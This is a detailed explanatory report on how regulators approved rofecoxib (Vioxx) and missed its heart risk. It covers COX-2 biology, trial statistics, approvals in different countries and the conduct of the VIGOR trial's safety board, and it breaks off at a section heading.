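# Vioxx: how drug regulators around the world missed the same heart risk

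## The drug, and how regulators judge a new medicine

Rofecoxib was a prescription painkiller for arthritis and acute pain. Merck, an American company that trades as Merck Sharp and Dohme outside North America, sold it mainly under the brand name Vioxx. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999, and Merck later sold it in more than 80 countries, though Japan never approved it. In 2000 a large trial called VIGOR found more heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib than among patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Regulators argued over what that result meant, but none of them took the drug off the market. Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004, after another trial, APPROVe, showed that the drug roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (Moslemzadeh,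 Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 million people had used it. Many national authorities had reviewed the drug separately, mostly on evidence that Merck had produced. Those reviews gave so little protection partly because of the drug's biology and partly because of how approval normally works.

### Why block only COX-2

Rofecoxib was a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen and naproxen. NSAIDs block enzymes called cyclooxygenases, or COX. These enzymes convert arachidonic acid, a fatty acid released from cell membranes, into an unstable intermediate, which other enzymes turn into a range of chemical messengers. Some of these messengers, the prostaglandins, cause pain and swelling in an inflamed joint, but they also protect the lining of the stomach. A drug that blocks all prostaglandin production therefore relieves the joint but leaves the stomach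 unprotected, and long use can cause ulcers and bleeding. Doctors had clear evidence of this damage by 1938, according to El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues (2022), in *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, and the NSAIDs developed up to the 1960s did not solve the problem.

Researchers then discovered that the body has two of these enzymes, which seemed to offer a way around the problem. COX-1 is active all the time in most tissues, including the stomach lining, while COX-2 appears mainly where inflammation triggers its production. The "COX-2 hypothesis" held that blocking COX-2 relieves pain, that blocking COX-1 harms the stomach, and that the older drugs had both effects because they blocked both enzymes. Animal studies supported it. *Selective inhibition of inducible cyclooxygenase 2 in vivo* (1994) compared an experimental COX-2 inhibitor with indomethacin, an older NSAID, in rats. Both drugs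 stopped prostaglandin production at the site of inflammation, but only indomethacin stopped it in the stomach and caused lesions there.

Chemists could build such drugs because the two enzymes differ slightly in shape. *Biological basis for the cardiovascular consequences of COX-2 inhibition* (Grosser, Fries and FitzGerald, 2006) describes a narrow tunnel leading to the working part of each enzyme. The tunnel in COX-2 is roomier and has a side pocket that COX-1 lacks, so a molecule with a bulky side chain fits COX-2 but not COX-1.

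The hypothesis oversimplified the biology. Later work showed that COX-2 also helps ulcers heal, and serious stomach complications from the older NSAIDs were already becoming less common before the new drugs arrived. The new drugs did benefit patients whose stomachs could not tolerate ordinary NSAIDs, but these patients made up a small part of the eventual market. Grosser, Fries and FitzGerald cite an estimate that fewer than 5 percent of the people who took COX-2 inhibitors had been at high risk of serious stomach harm from the older drugs. For everyone else, even a modest new risk could outweigh the benefit.

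### Prostacyclin and thromboxane

COX-1 and COX-2 also affect blood clotting. Mature platelets, the cell fragments that clump together to stop bleeding, contain COX-1 but no COX-2. They use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which makes platelets clump and narrows blood vessels. The vessels make prostacyclin, which inhibits clumping and widens them. A COX-2 inhibitor does not stop platelets from making thromboxane, because they have no COX-2 to block. If the body depends on COX-2 for much of its prostacyclin, the drug therefore lowers prostacyclin without lowering thromboxane, which could make clots more likely. A clot causes a heart attack if it blocks an artery of the heart, or a stroke if it blocks an artery in the brain.

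Researchers had human evidence for parts of this chain by the time rofecoxib reached the market. In *Systemic Biosynthesis of Prostacyclin by Cyclooxygenase (COX)-2* (1999), volunteers took either ibuprofen or celecoxib, the other early COX-2 inhibitor, and only ibuprofen reduced the platelet clumping that depends on thromboxane. Grosser, Fries and FitzGerald report that celecoxib and rofecoxib, while still in development, both lowered a breakdown product of prostacyclin in urine about as much as older NSAIDs did, but neither lowered thromboxane. Since two chemically different drugs had the same effect, the likely cause was the blocking of COX-2 rather than a property of one molecule.

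Prostacyclin acts like a brake on platelets, restraining them against every known trigger, of which thromboxane is only one. The same three authors call it "misplaced" to picture prostacyclin and thromboxane as opposite sides of a pair of scales. Mice that lack the receptor for prostacyclin clot more readily when something else provokes it, but they do not form clots spontaneously. Losing prostacyclin also raises blood pressure and speeds up the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, at least in mice, and these are slow processes.

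Patients who already have a strong tendency to clot should therefore come to harm quickly, and healthier patients only after long treatment. This makes a short trial in people with healthy hearts the least likely to show the harm. Two later trials of valdecoxib, a related drug, fit the prediction for clot-prone patients. Their patients had just had heart bypass surgery, and those on the drug had about three times as many heart attacks and strokes after only 10 to 14 days of treatment.

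Researchers still dispute parts of the mechanism. According to the review *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* (2017), a drug must block more than 95 percent of COX-1 before it affects platelets much. Only aspirin does so reliably, though naproxen sometimes does at high doses. An aspirin-like effect therefore cannot explain the lower risk of most older NSAIDs, and the review treats the overall strength of COX-2 inhibition as the more important factor. Researchers also disagree about where the relevant prostacyclin comes from. *Widening the Prostacyclin Paradigm* (Vinokurova, Lopes-Pires and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which arteries removed from mice and humans made it with COX-1, and calls the origin of its breakdown product in urine controversial. The paper still accepts that blocking COX-2 raises the risk of heart disease in people. In 1999 that risk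 was plausible, but nobody had tested for it in a trial large enough to settle the question.

### What the regulator reviews

Regulators usually rely on the company that wants to sell a drug to test it. The company, called the sponsor, tests the drug in the laboratory and in animals, then designs and pays for a series of trials in people. It sends the results to the regulator in a file called the dossier. The FDA's *New Drug Development and Review Process* says that the agency's drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", although it does some limited research. In Europe too, most of the evidence on a medicine comes from studies that its developer funded, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), but those studies have to follow international rules on design, recording and reporting.

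At the FDA, a medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. The team has 6 to 10 months to reach a decision once it accepts the application as complete. In the EU's central procedure, two committee members from different countries lead separate assessments, each with their own team, according to EMA's *From lab to patient timeline*. The committee can demand further analyses, and an unresolved major objection rules out approval. In both systems, the drug's benefits must outweigh its known risks for the patients meant to take it. The regulator also approves the label, the official information that tells doctors what the drug is for and what to watch out for.

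A reviewer can find errors in a dossier, reanalyse its data and ask for more, but cannot know the result of a trial that nobody ran. How much testing is enough is partly a matter of convention, and regulators in different countries share the convention. The ICH, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards, has a guideline for drugs that patients will take over long periods. The ICH considers 300 to 600 patients usually adequate for detecting delayed harms that affect between 0.5 and 5 percent of users, and it looks for about 100 patients with at least a year on the drug. Suppose 1 in 100 patients of the relevant age would have a heart attack in a year anyway. Among 100 patients, one would expect a single heart attack, and a drug that doubled the rate would add one more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

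The approval studies of the first three COX-2 inhibitors had this weakness. Most of them enrolled hundreds of people for less than six months, and they counted ulcers that doctors could see through an endoscope, a camera passed into the stomach. The new drugs did very well on that measure. Grosser, Fries and FitzGerald judge that the studies were too short and too small to rule out a risk of heart attack or stroke.

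### Reading a trial

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so any differences between the groups, other than the treatment, are due to chance. One group may receive a placebo, which is a pill with no active ingredient, or an active comparator, which is another working drug. An active comparator is often the practical choice when patients are in pain and cannot go months without relief.

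In a hypothetical trial, 2,000 patients take a new painkiller for a year and 2,000 take a placebo. Twenty people on the drug have a heart attack, compared with ten on the placebo. The absolute risk is the share of people affected, which is 1 percent on the drug and 0.5 percent on the placebo, a difference of 5 heart attacks per 1,000 patients. The relative risk is the first rate divided by the second, or 2. "Twice the risk" and "half a percentage point more" describe the same result, and a reader who sees only one of them can easily be misled.

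Thirty heart attacks are few, and chance could have shared them out unevenly. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. It is a range calculated in such a way that, if researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true relative risk. For a relative risk, the usual approximation divides and multiplies the estimate by a factor that depends almost entirely on the number of events:

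factor = e^(1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/10)) ≈ 2.1

The interval therefore runs from about 0.9 to 4.3. It includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result is not statistically significant. But it also includes a fourfold increase in risk, so the result does not show that the drug is safe. With ten times as many patients and the same rates, there would be 200 heart attacks against 100, the interval would narrow to between 1.6 and 2.5, and little doubt would remain that the drug is associated with harm.

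An active comparator creates a different problem, which enrolling more patients does not solve. Suppose the comparison group in the example took an older painkiller instead of a placebo, and the figures were still 20 heart attacks on the new drug and 10 on the old one. If untreated patients would have had 10, the new drug doubled the risk. If they would have had 20, the new drug had no effect and the old one halved the risk. The relative risk is 2 in both cases. VIGOR left this ambiguity because it compared rofecoxib with naproxen and had no placebo group.

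### Looking for harm after approval

Because approval trials are limited, regulators keep looking for harm after a drug goes on sale. They can ask for new trials, but these are slow and expensive. They can also study health records, which show who received a drug and who later fell ill. For decades, however, they have relied mainly on spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and companies notify the authorities when they suspect that a drug has caused an illness. Analysts then search the pooled reports for a safety signal, typically a drug and an illness that are reported together more often than expected from the rest of the database.

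Spontaneous reporting depends on someone suspecting the drug. People readily do so with Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction that drugs often cause, and the review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (2024) gives it as an example of what such reports capture well. Heart attacks are much harder to link to a drug because older people also have them without it. A family doctor with 100 older patients on a new painkiller might expect one heart attack a year among them even if the drug were harmless. Chance alone would bring two or more in about one year out of four. If the drug doubled the risk, the average would rise to two, but the doctor would still see one or none in about two years out of five. A sensible doctor would have no reason to blame the drug on that evidence. Yet across a million such patients,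 it would cause 10,000 extra heart attacks a year.

Each case can also be readily explained by something other than the drug, since the patients are often old and rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of a heart attack. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (2007) considered it very unlikely that a clinician in the early 2000s would have connected a heart attack with rofecoxib and reported it. Even reactions that doctors could recognise are underreported. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious reactions go unreported.

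The reports on rofecoxib followed this pattern. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) examined reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of suspected side effects. The first report of an acute heart attack that named rofecoxib as the suspect dated from the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the drug's launch. The combination crossed the usual statistical threshold for a signal in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports, 93 percent of them about heart attacks that occurred before the withdrawal. The exact dates are uncertain because the listed search terms include "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", and earlier reports may be filed under the second term.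 That omission less easily explains the late surge. Doctors and patients reported in large numbers after news coverage linked the drug to heart attacks, and Patadia and colleagues wonder whether lawyers encouraged some of them.

Health records avoid this problem, since a hospital records a heart attack whether or not anyone suspects a drug. But nobody assigned patients to rofecoxib at random, so those who took it may have differed from those who did not in ways that affect the heart. Grosser, Fries and FitzGerald add that studies of these records are poor at detecting a rise of 1 or 2 percentage points in an illness already common among the people studied, and that prescription databases miss the aspirin and ibuprofen that patients buy over the counter.

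## Approval in more than 80 countries, 1998 to 2000

Merck applied to the FDA for US approval of rofecoxib in November 1998. The application included evidence that the drug lowered prostacyclin in people, but Merck had no trial large enough to show whether the drug also caused heart attacks. Regulators approved rofecoxib anyway, first in the United States in May 1999 and then, by January 2000, in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

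### What Merck knew about clotting

When Merck began its main arthritis trials in June 1995, researchers expected that a drug like rofecoxib would not affect platelets, so patients would go without the heart protection that aspirin, and perhaps some other NSAIDs, provides. In *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), which it wrote for the FDA's advisers after the withdrawal, Merck maintains that nobody had at that time raised the more serious concern that such a drug might cause clots.

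The concern about heart risk arose from a study by Merck and outside scientists of how COX-2 inhibitors affect kidney function. Urine measurements from the study showed that rofecoxib lowered prostacyclin by 50 to 70 percent, which suggested that the body makes most of its prostacyclin with COX-2. Laboratory work had suggested otherwise, because it had found plenty of COX-1 in the cells that line blood vessels but COX-2 only under special conditions. Merck had the urine result several months before the last of its osteoarthritis trials ended.

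When Merck applied for approval, nothing had ruled out the clotting theory, and the only direct way to test it was to count heart attacks in patients. After 1998, Merck ran experiments on rabbits and dogs that suggested arteries rely on COX-1.

In the second half of 1998, Merck set up panels of outside cardiologists, neurologists and vascular specialists to judge every suspected clot in its future COX-2 trials, without knowing which drug the patient had taken. The company listed three open questions: whether COX-2 inhibitors promote clots, whether some older NSAIDs prevent them, and whether COX-2 inhibitors might protect the heart by keeping fatty deposits in the arteries from rupturing. It planned to pool events from many trials because it expected any single trial to be too small. The panels came too late for the osteoarthritis trials in the application, where the doctors running each trial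 had classified the events themselves.

Merck officials also discussed the risk among themselves. California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a 1997 message in which Merck official Briggs Morrison worried that a trial might find significantly more blood clots on Vioxx than on aspirin, which he said would "kill the drug". Officials also proposed studies designed to "minimize the unflattering comparison" with cheaper, older painkillers. Because Vioxx does not act on platelets, anyone would expect it to do worse than aspirin on clots, so Morrison's message is weak evidence that Merck thought the drug itself was harmful. It is better evidence that officials saw clots as a commercial threat two years before launch and knew that a trial's design would affect how many were found.

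### Eight trials and 5,400 patients

The heart data in the application came from eight double-blind trials with about 5,400 osteoarthritis patients. Six of the trials had a placebo group. The main comparison drugs were diclofenac and ibuprofen, two older NSAIDs. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, gave a US Senate committee a different figure in November 2004 of about 5,000 patients, counting only those on Vioxx. Her count presumably includes trials for other uses, such as acute pain.

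Time on the drug matters as much as the number of people treated. Researchers combine the two in patient-years, so two people treated for six months each count as one patient-year. The average patient on rofecoxib took it for less than three months in the comparison with placebo and about six months in the comparison with older NSAIDs. Some patients stayed on it much longer, and 786 were still taking it after a year. The international guideline recommends about 100 such patients, so Merck had more than met the usual standard.

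The table gives Merck's counts. "Thrombotic events" here include heart attacks, strokes, angina, clots in the leg and several other diagnoses. The relative risks for heart attack alone are calculated from Merck's counts with the approximation introduced earlier. Some rofecoxib patients appear in both rows.

| Rofecoxib compared with | Patient-years (rofecoxib / comparator) | Patients with thrombotic events | Relative risk (95% interval) | Heart attacks | Relative risk (95% interval) |
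|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 516 / 156 | 14 / 4 | 1.06 (0.34 to 3.23) | 3 / 2 | 0.5 (0.1 to 2.7) |
| Older NSAIDs | 1,657 / 706 | 34 / 16 | 0.92 (0.50 to 1.67) | 8 / 3 | 1.1 (0.3 to 4.3) |

Merck concluded that rofecoxib, placebo and the older NSAIDs had similar rates. That was a fair reading of the comparison with older NSAIDs for thrombotic events as a whole, because the confidence interval excluded a doubling of risk. However, later research linked diclofenac, one of the older NSAIDs, to heart risk, so matching those drugs did not prove that rofecoxib was safe. The comparison with placebo avoids that problem, but its data were compatible with rofecoxib carrying anywhere from a third to three times the risk of placebo.

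For heart attacks alone the trials were hopelessly small. Suppose that patients on older NSAIDs have 0.4 heart attacks per 100 patient-years, which is close to what the trials recorded, and that rofecoxib doubles the rate. The expected numbers are then:

older NSAIDs: 706 × 0.004 ≈ 2.8 heart attacks

rofecoxib: 1,657 × 0.008 ≈ 13.3 heart attacks

factor = e^(1.96 × √(1/13.3 + 1/2.8)) ≈ 3.6

Even if the trials had produced exactly the expected numbers, the confidence interval around the relative risk of 2 would have been inconclusive, running from about 0.6 to 7.3. Allowing for chance, trials of this size would detect a true doubling less than one time in five. To detect it four times in five, Merck would have needed roughly 6,000 patient-years in each group, or about five times the total it had. The placebo comparison was even weaker, because at the same underlying rate, 156 patient-years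 would produce less than one heart attack.

The choice of patients made the trials even less likely to reveal a heart risk. In *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*, Whitstock, Pearce and colleagues (2011) examined 14 rofecoxib studies that were available in Australia by early 2001, a somewhat wider set than the eight trials in the application. The osteoarthritis trials excluded people who had severe angina, heart failure or severe kidney disease, who needed anticoagulants, or who had had a stroke or mini-stroke in the previous two years. The rheumatoid arthritis trials also excluded anyone who had had a heart attack within a year. Using hospital and prescription records from Western Australia, the researchers found that most of the arthritis patients aged 65 and over in their sample had a major illness that the trials had excluded.

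Some of the trial patients did have health problems. Whitstock and colleagues also list high blood pressure among the exclusions, yet by Merck's figures about 40 percent of the patients in the comparison with older NSAIDs had it, and nearly 8 percent had a history of symptomatic artery disease. The exclusions seem to have removed only the sickest patients, but a short trial had the best chance of showing harm in those patients.

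Accounts of the case often mention another small trial, Study 090, as an early warning. It compared a low dose of rofecoxib, 12.5 mg a day, with the older NSAID nabumetone in osteoarthritis patients, who could also take low-dose aspirin. It was not in the analysis that Merck filed in 1998, where the only nabumetone trial was a different six-week study. Merck sent the FDA the report on Study 090 in 2000 to support its application to change the label after VIGOR. The FDA's statistical review, Li's *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, left the study out on the grounds that it was short, used a low dose and lacked the power to assess heart safety. That was a reasonable objection to drawing a conclusion from Study 090 alone, but the trials behind the approval had much the same weakness.

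### The FDA's review

The FDA gave rofecoxib a priority review, with a six-month target, because the drug was expected to cause fewer ulcers and bleeds than existing painkillers. The FDA's approval letter (1999) lists more than 100 submissions from Merck between 23 November 1998 and 19 May 1999, including 45 in March. On 20 April, an advisory committee of outside experts reviewed the evidence on pain relief and on the drug's effects on the stomach and heart, and supported approval.

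The agency's own medical reviewers were less reassured about the heart risk. They wrote that they could not draw meaningful conclusions from so few events, spread over different doses and lengths of treatment, according to The Pink Sheet Daily's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*. (An NDA, or new drug application, is the American name for the dossier.) Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Questioned In Original NDA, Review Docs Show* adds that the reviewers called for further studies of whether Vioxx might increase cardiovascular events. Their conclusion matches the calculation above. Kweder told the Senate in 2004 that the original data "did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke". This was accurate, but it left out that the data were unlikely to show such a risk even if there was one.

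The FDA approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999 (*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*) for osteoarthritis at 12.5 or 25 mg a day, and for acute pain and menstrual pain at 50 mg. The approval letter barred Merck from suggesting in its advertising that blocking only COX-2 made the drug safer than its trials had shown, or from claiming, without adequate trials to prove it, that the drug caused fewer serious stomach complications than other NSAIDs. The letter did not mention the heart, and the only further trials the FDA requested in it were in children.

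The FDA did not require more heart studies as a condition of selling the drug, although its reviewers had called for them. That decision was partly defensible. VIGOR had started in January 1999, with over 8,000 patients to enrol and Merck's new panels to judge every suspected clot, so the agency could expect much better data within about a year. The FDA had also advised on the trial's dose. But Merck had designed VIGOR to count stomach complications, and the trial had no placebo group.

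### Approvals outside the United States

Medsafe's *COX-2 Inhibitors* (2004), a bulletin from New Zealand's drug regulator, puts the number of countries that approved rofecoxib at more than 80. The main early decisions were these:

| Country | Approval | Route |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 May 1999 | National priority review |
| United Kingdom | 1999 | National assessment |
| Other EU states | After the UK | Mutual recognition |
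| Canada | 1999 | National decision |
| Australia | 30 June 1999 | National decision |
| New Zealand | January 2000 | National decision |
| Japan | Never | Merck halted the phase III trials in 2004 |

Australia almost certainly approved Vioxx on 30 June 1999, although some published chronologies put the approval in October. The Australian regulator gave the June date when it announced the recall in 2004. *医薬品安全性情報* (2004), a drug-safety bulletin from Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences, relays that announcement along with the Canadian and British ones. The June date also fits the Federal Court of Australia's *Merck Sharp & Dohme (Australia) Pty Ltd v Peterson* (2011), a class action judgment that describes the claimants as people who took Vioxx after 30 June 1999. Australians began to use the drug widely only after February 2001, when the government started to subsidise it.

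Other EU countries relied mainly on the United Kingdom's assessment of rofecoxib. The European Medicines Agency (2004) confirmed after the withdrawal that the drug had been licensed through mutual recognition rather than the central procedure, which grants a single EU-wide licence. Under mutual recognition, a company first obtains a licence in one member state, called the reference state, which for rofecoxib was the United Kingdom. The reference state's agency writes an assessment report, and the company sends the same dossier to the other states where it wants to sell the drug. Those states have 90 days to accept the report or object that the drug could endanger public health. If they cannot settle an objection among themselves, the EU's scientific committee arbitrates. Each state then issues its own licence, with the same label everywhere.

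This avoids much repeated work, and a second team still reads the first team's report. But the second team starts from a finished report in favour of approval and has three months to find a reason to disagree. Rofecoxib went through one full assessment in the EU, which had 15 members in 1999, so a list of European approvals suggests more scrutiny than took place.

It is harder to tell how deeply the other agencies analysed the heart data. Australia's regulator examines the results of all three trial phases before it registers a drug, according to Whitstock and colleagues, but when they wrote in 2011 it had only recently begun to publish its assessments. Outsiders know about the American reviewers' doubts because the FDA's review documents became public. Reviewers in London, Ottawa or Canberra may or may not have had the same doubts in 1999.

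The trials were largely the same from country to country. Li reports that Merck's original US application included a pooled analysis of about eight mid- and late-stage trials. Whitstock and colleagues found that the studies available in Australia also included a pooled analysis of eight trials, very probably the same ones. Medsafe stated in 2004 that the trials before marketing had not detected the risk, much as Kweder had said of the American data. A more careful reviewer could have noticed the wide uncertainty about the risk, as the FDA's reviewers did, but could not have resolved it.

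### Why Japan never approved it

Japan normally expected companies to test a foreign drug in Japanese patients before approval. In July 2001, more than two years after the American approval, Merck's Japanese partner Banyu Pharmaceutical started an international study of rofecoxib in osteoarthritis, according to Pharma Japan's *Int'l Study on Rofecoxib in OA Patients Begins* (2001). The study compared rofecoxib with loxoprofen, an NSAID sold in Japan as Loxonin. Rofecoxib was still in phase III in Japan, the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval, when Merck withdrew the drug three years later. The Japanese trials then stopped.

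Rofecoxib stayed off the Japanese market because Banyu started late and further trials were needed, not because of caution about the heart. The NIHS bulletin of October 2004 gives the Japanese status of each drug it discusses, listing several others as "application pending" but rofecoxib as "phase III halted". So there seems to have been no application for the authorities to refuse. Banyu also began its study more than a year after VIGOR had shown an excess of heart attacks, and the Japanese programme continued until Merck itself ended it.

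The loxoprofen study might not have settled whether Vioxx harmed the heart either. In cell tests that Japanese reviewers later examined, the active form of loxoprofen blocked COX-1 at about one-seventieth of the concentration it needed to block COX-2. For naproxen, the figure was about one-eighth. If patients on Vioxx had had more heart attacks than those on loxoprofen, the result would therefore have been as ambiguous as the excess over naproxen in VIGOR.

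Celecoxib did go through a full Japanese review. Its makers applied in December 2002, four years after the United States approved it, and the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) cleared it only in October 2006. The agency's report, PMDA's *審査報告書* (2006), rests partly on Japanese trials against both placebo and loxoprofen. The makers had applied to sell the drug for six conditions, but withdrew four, including lower back pain, after reviewers objected that they had not studied the dose properly in those four. The maximum daily dose was also lower than requested, at 400 mg instead of 600 mg for rheumatoid arthritis and 200 mg instead of 400 mg for osteoarthritis.

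The PMDA also asked the makers whether blocking COX-2 could upset the balance between prostacyclin and thromboxane and so cause heart attacks. The makers replied that animal studies conflicted, and that rofecoxib's heart risk might come from its own chemistry. In laboratory tests, rofecoxib promoted the oxidation of LDL cholesterol, a step in the build-up of fatty deposits in arteries, and celecoxib did not. The reviewers thought an effect of the whole class was more likely, because valdecoxib, a different molecule, had also harmed patients after bypass surgery.

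This was tougher questioning than rofecoxib seems to have faced anywhere in 1999, but the PMDA had hindsight. The makers cited the APPROVe trial and papers from 2005 in their answers, so at least this part of the exchange took place after Merck had withdrawn rofecoxib. The exchange is therefore poor evidence of what Japanese reviewers would have done with Merck's dossier in 1998. Although the PMDA was suspicious of the class, it still approved celecoxib, with warnings about the heart and a call for further study of long-term safety after launch.

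## The VIGOR trial and its heart attack figures

VIGOR, short for Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research, was the first trial of rofecoxib large enough to reveal a heart risk, but Merck ran it to persuade the FDA to remove the warning about stomach damage that the drug had carried since it went on sale. Patients taking rofecoxib in earlier trials had developed fewer ulcers, but doctors disagreed about whether this meant fewer bleeds and other emergencies, so Merck designed VIGOR to find out.

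### A trial built around the stomach

*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Two of its authors were Merck employees. Between January and July 1999, the researchers enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centres in 22 countries. They randomly assigned 4,047 to 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day and 4,029 to 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug. The average patient was 58 years old, four in five were women, and the median follow-up was nine months.

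The main outcome was a "confirmed" stomach event, meaning a perforation, obstruction, bleed or symptomatic ulcer that an outside committee had verified. According to Li, the FDA's statistical reviewer, Merck first planned to stop the trial once 95 patients had had such an event. The FDA cared more about the "complicated" events, which were the perforations, obstructions and severe bleeds, so Merck raised the target to 120 confirmed events, including at least 40 complicated ones. This made the trial longer, which also left more time for heart attacks to occur.

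VIGOR tested rofecoxib at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. This made the trial a demanding test of the drug's effect on the stomach, but it also left room to argue that any harm to the heart would not occur at ordinary doses. The trial had no placebo group. The researchers excluded people who had had a heart attack or bypass surgery in the past year, or a stroke in the past two. They also excluded anyone who took aspirin, which made sense because aspirin damages the stomach and would have blurred the main comparison. But this meant that nobody on rofecoxib had aspirin's protection against clots, including the 4 percent of patients whose medical history would have justified taking it under FDA criteria.

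Merck's outside panels judged the suspected clots, but VIGOR's own plan included no separate analysis of heart attacks.

### The safety board

Doctors in a blinded trial cannot see whether one group is doing worse, so a small board usually reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. VIGOR's board had five members, including its chairman, Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Timeline* (2007), a chronology by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that the board learned in October 1999 that patients on rofecoxib were having fewer ulcers and bleeds, and in November that 79 of about 4,000 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, against 41 on naproxen. The minutes record that "while the trends are disconcerting, the numbers of events are small".

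The numbers were large enough to be informative. By the approximation introduced earlier, 79 against 41 gives a relative risk of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.3 to 2.8. The board still had some reason for caution, because checking the data repeatedly makes a chance difference more likely to appear, and the count combined deaths with heart problems. The board also had a real benefit to weigh. Li reports that the trial's planned interim analysis found confirmed stomach events in 20 patients on rofecoxib and 46 on naproxen.

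In December the risk of death or serious heart problems was still twice as high on rofecoxib as on naproxen. The board voted to continue the trial but asked Merck for a plan to analyse the heart results. It later explained, correctly, that it could not tell whether rofecoxib was causing the harm or naproxen was preventing it. Under either explanation, patients on rofecoxib were having more heart problems than they would have had on naproxen. Several experts whom NPR interviewed in 2006, including the cardiologist Eric Topol, thought the board should have stopped the trial, though they were judging with hindsight.

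Merck did not want to analyse VIGOR's heart results separately. It proposed waiting to combine them with results from other trials, consistent with its 1998 plan to pool results. Weinblatt insisted on a separate analysis, and in February 2000 the two sides agreed to analyse the heart problems reported by 10 February. The trial ended on 17 March, according to Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*.

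NPR also found that Weinblatt had financial ties to Merck. On 7 February, he declared that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock. On 15 February, he agreed to join a Merck advisory board on Vioxx, for 12 days' work over two years at $5,000 a day, and he signed the contract on 6 March. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR Trial* (2006), a blog post that quotes NPR's reporting at length, includes Weinblatt's reply that he had used his independent medical judgment throughout and that the safety board "had completed its task" before he took the advisory work. The board had held its last formal meeting by then, but some patients were still taking the drugs when he signed.

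Another member, David Bjorkman, told NPR that he had not given talks for Merck while on the board, then found in his records that he had given some in the summer of 1999. A Merck employee also attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. A Merck lawyer said her presence had not stifled discussion.

None of this proves that money influenced the vote to continue, which came two months before the consulting offer. The cut-off date is harder to defend, because Weinblatt settled it with Merck in the same month he agreed to become its paid adviser. Merck did not receive the trial's results until March, but one of its employees had already heard the board discuss the heart problems.

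### Fewer bleeds, more heart attacks

The table shows the main results. The figures for stomach events and for all serious thrombotic events come from Li's review. The heart attack figures come from *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a statement by three of the journal's editors. Rates are per 100 patient-years, and a relative risk below 1 favours rofecoxib.

| Outcome | Rofecoxib: patients (rate) | Naproxen: patients (rate) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
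|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed stomach events | 56 (2.08) | 121 (4.49) | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.64) |
| Complicated stomach events only | 16 (0.59) | 37 (1.37) | 0.43 (0.24 to 0.78) |
| Heart attacks, as published | 17 (0.73) | 4 (0.17) | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| Heart attacks, full count | 20 (0.74) | 4 (0.15) | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| All serious thrombotic events | 45 (1.67) | 19 (0.70) | 2.37 (1.39 to 4.06) |

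Accounts of VIGOR report that rofecoxib multiplied the risk by two, four or five compared with naproxen. The fourfold and fivefold figures are for heart attacks alone, and the twofold figure is for all serious harm from clots, including strokes. The relative risk for heart attacks is much less certain, because only four patients on naproxen had one. Strokes caused by clots were about equally common in the two groups, at 0.2 percent, and so were deaths from cardiovascular causes. Serious harm from clots occurred in 26 more patients on rofecoxib than on naproxen, and heart attacks accounted for 16 of the 26.

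On the stomach, Merck had what it wanted. Rofecoxib roughly halved the rate of confirmed events, and the result held up when Li adjusted for age, earlier ulcers and other differences between patients. Bombardier and colleagues expressed the benefit in a form that doctors find useful, calculating that 41 patients would need treatment to spare one of them a stomach event. The same arithmetic works for the other outcomes in the table, taking one year of treatment with rofecoxib instead of naproxen:

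one complicated stomach event avoided: 1 ÷ (0.0137 − 0.0059) ≈ 130 patients

one extra serious thrombotic event: 1 ÷ (0.0167 − 0.0070) ≈ 100 patients

In this trial, rofecoxib caused or failed to prevent slightly more serious clots than it prevented serious stomach complications. The figure of 41 looks much better because it includes ulcers that caused symptoms but no perforation, obstruction or severe bleed.

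Other results also favored naproxen. Li counted 28 patients on rofecoxib who left the trial because of high blood pressure, and 6 on naproxen. Heart failure affected 19 patients on rofecoxib and 9 on naproxen, a difference that chance could more easily explain. Serious adverse events of any kind affected 378 patients on rofecoxib and 315 on naproxen, a statistically significant increase of about a fifth. There were 22 deaths on rofecoxib and 15 on naproxen, too few to tell whether the drugs differed.

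### How the paper presented the heart attacks

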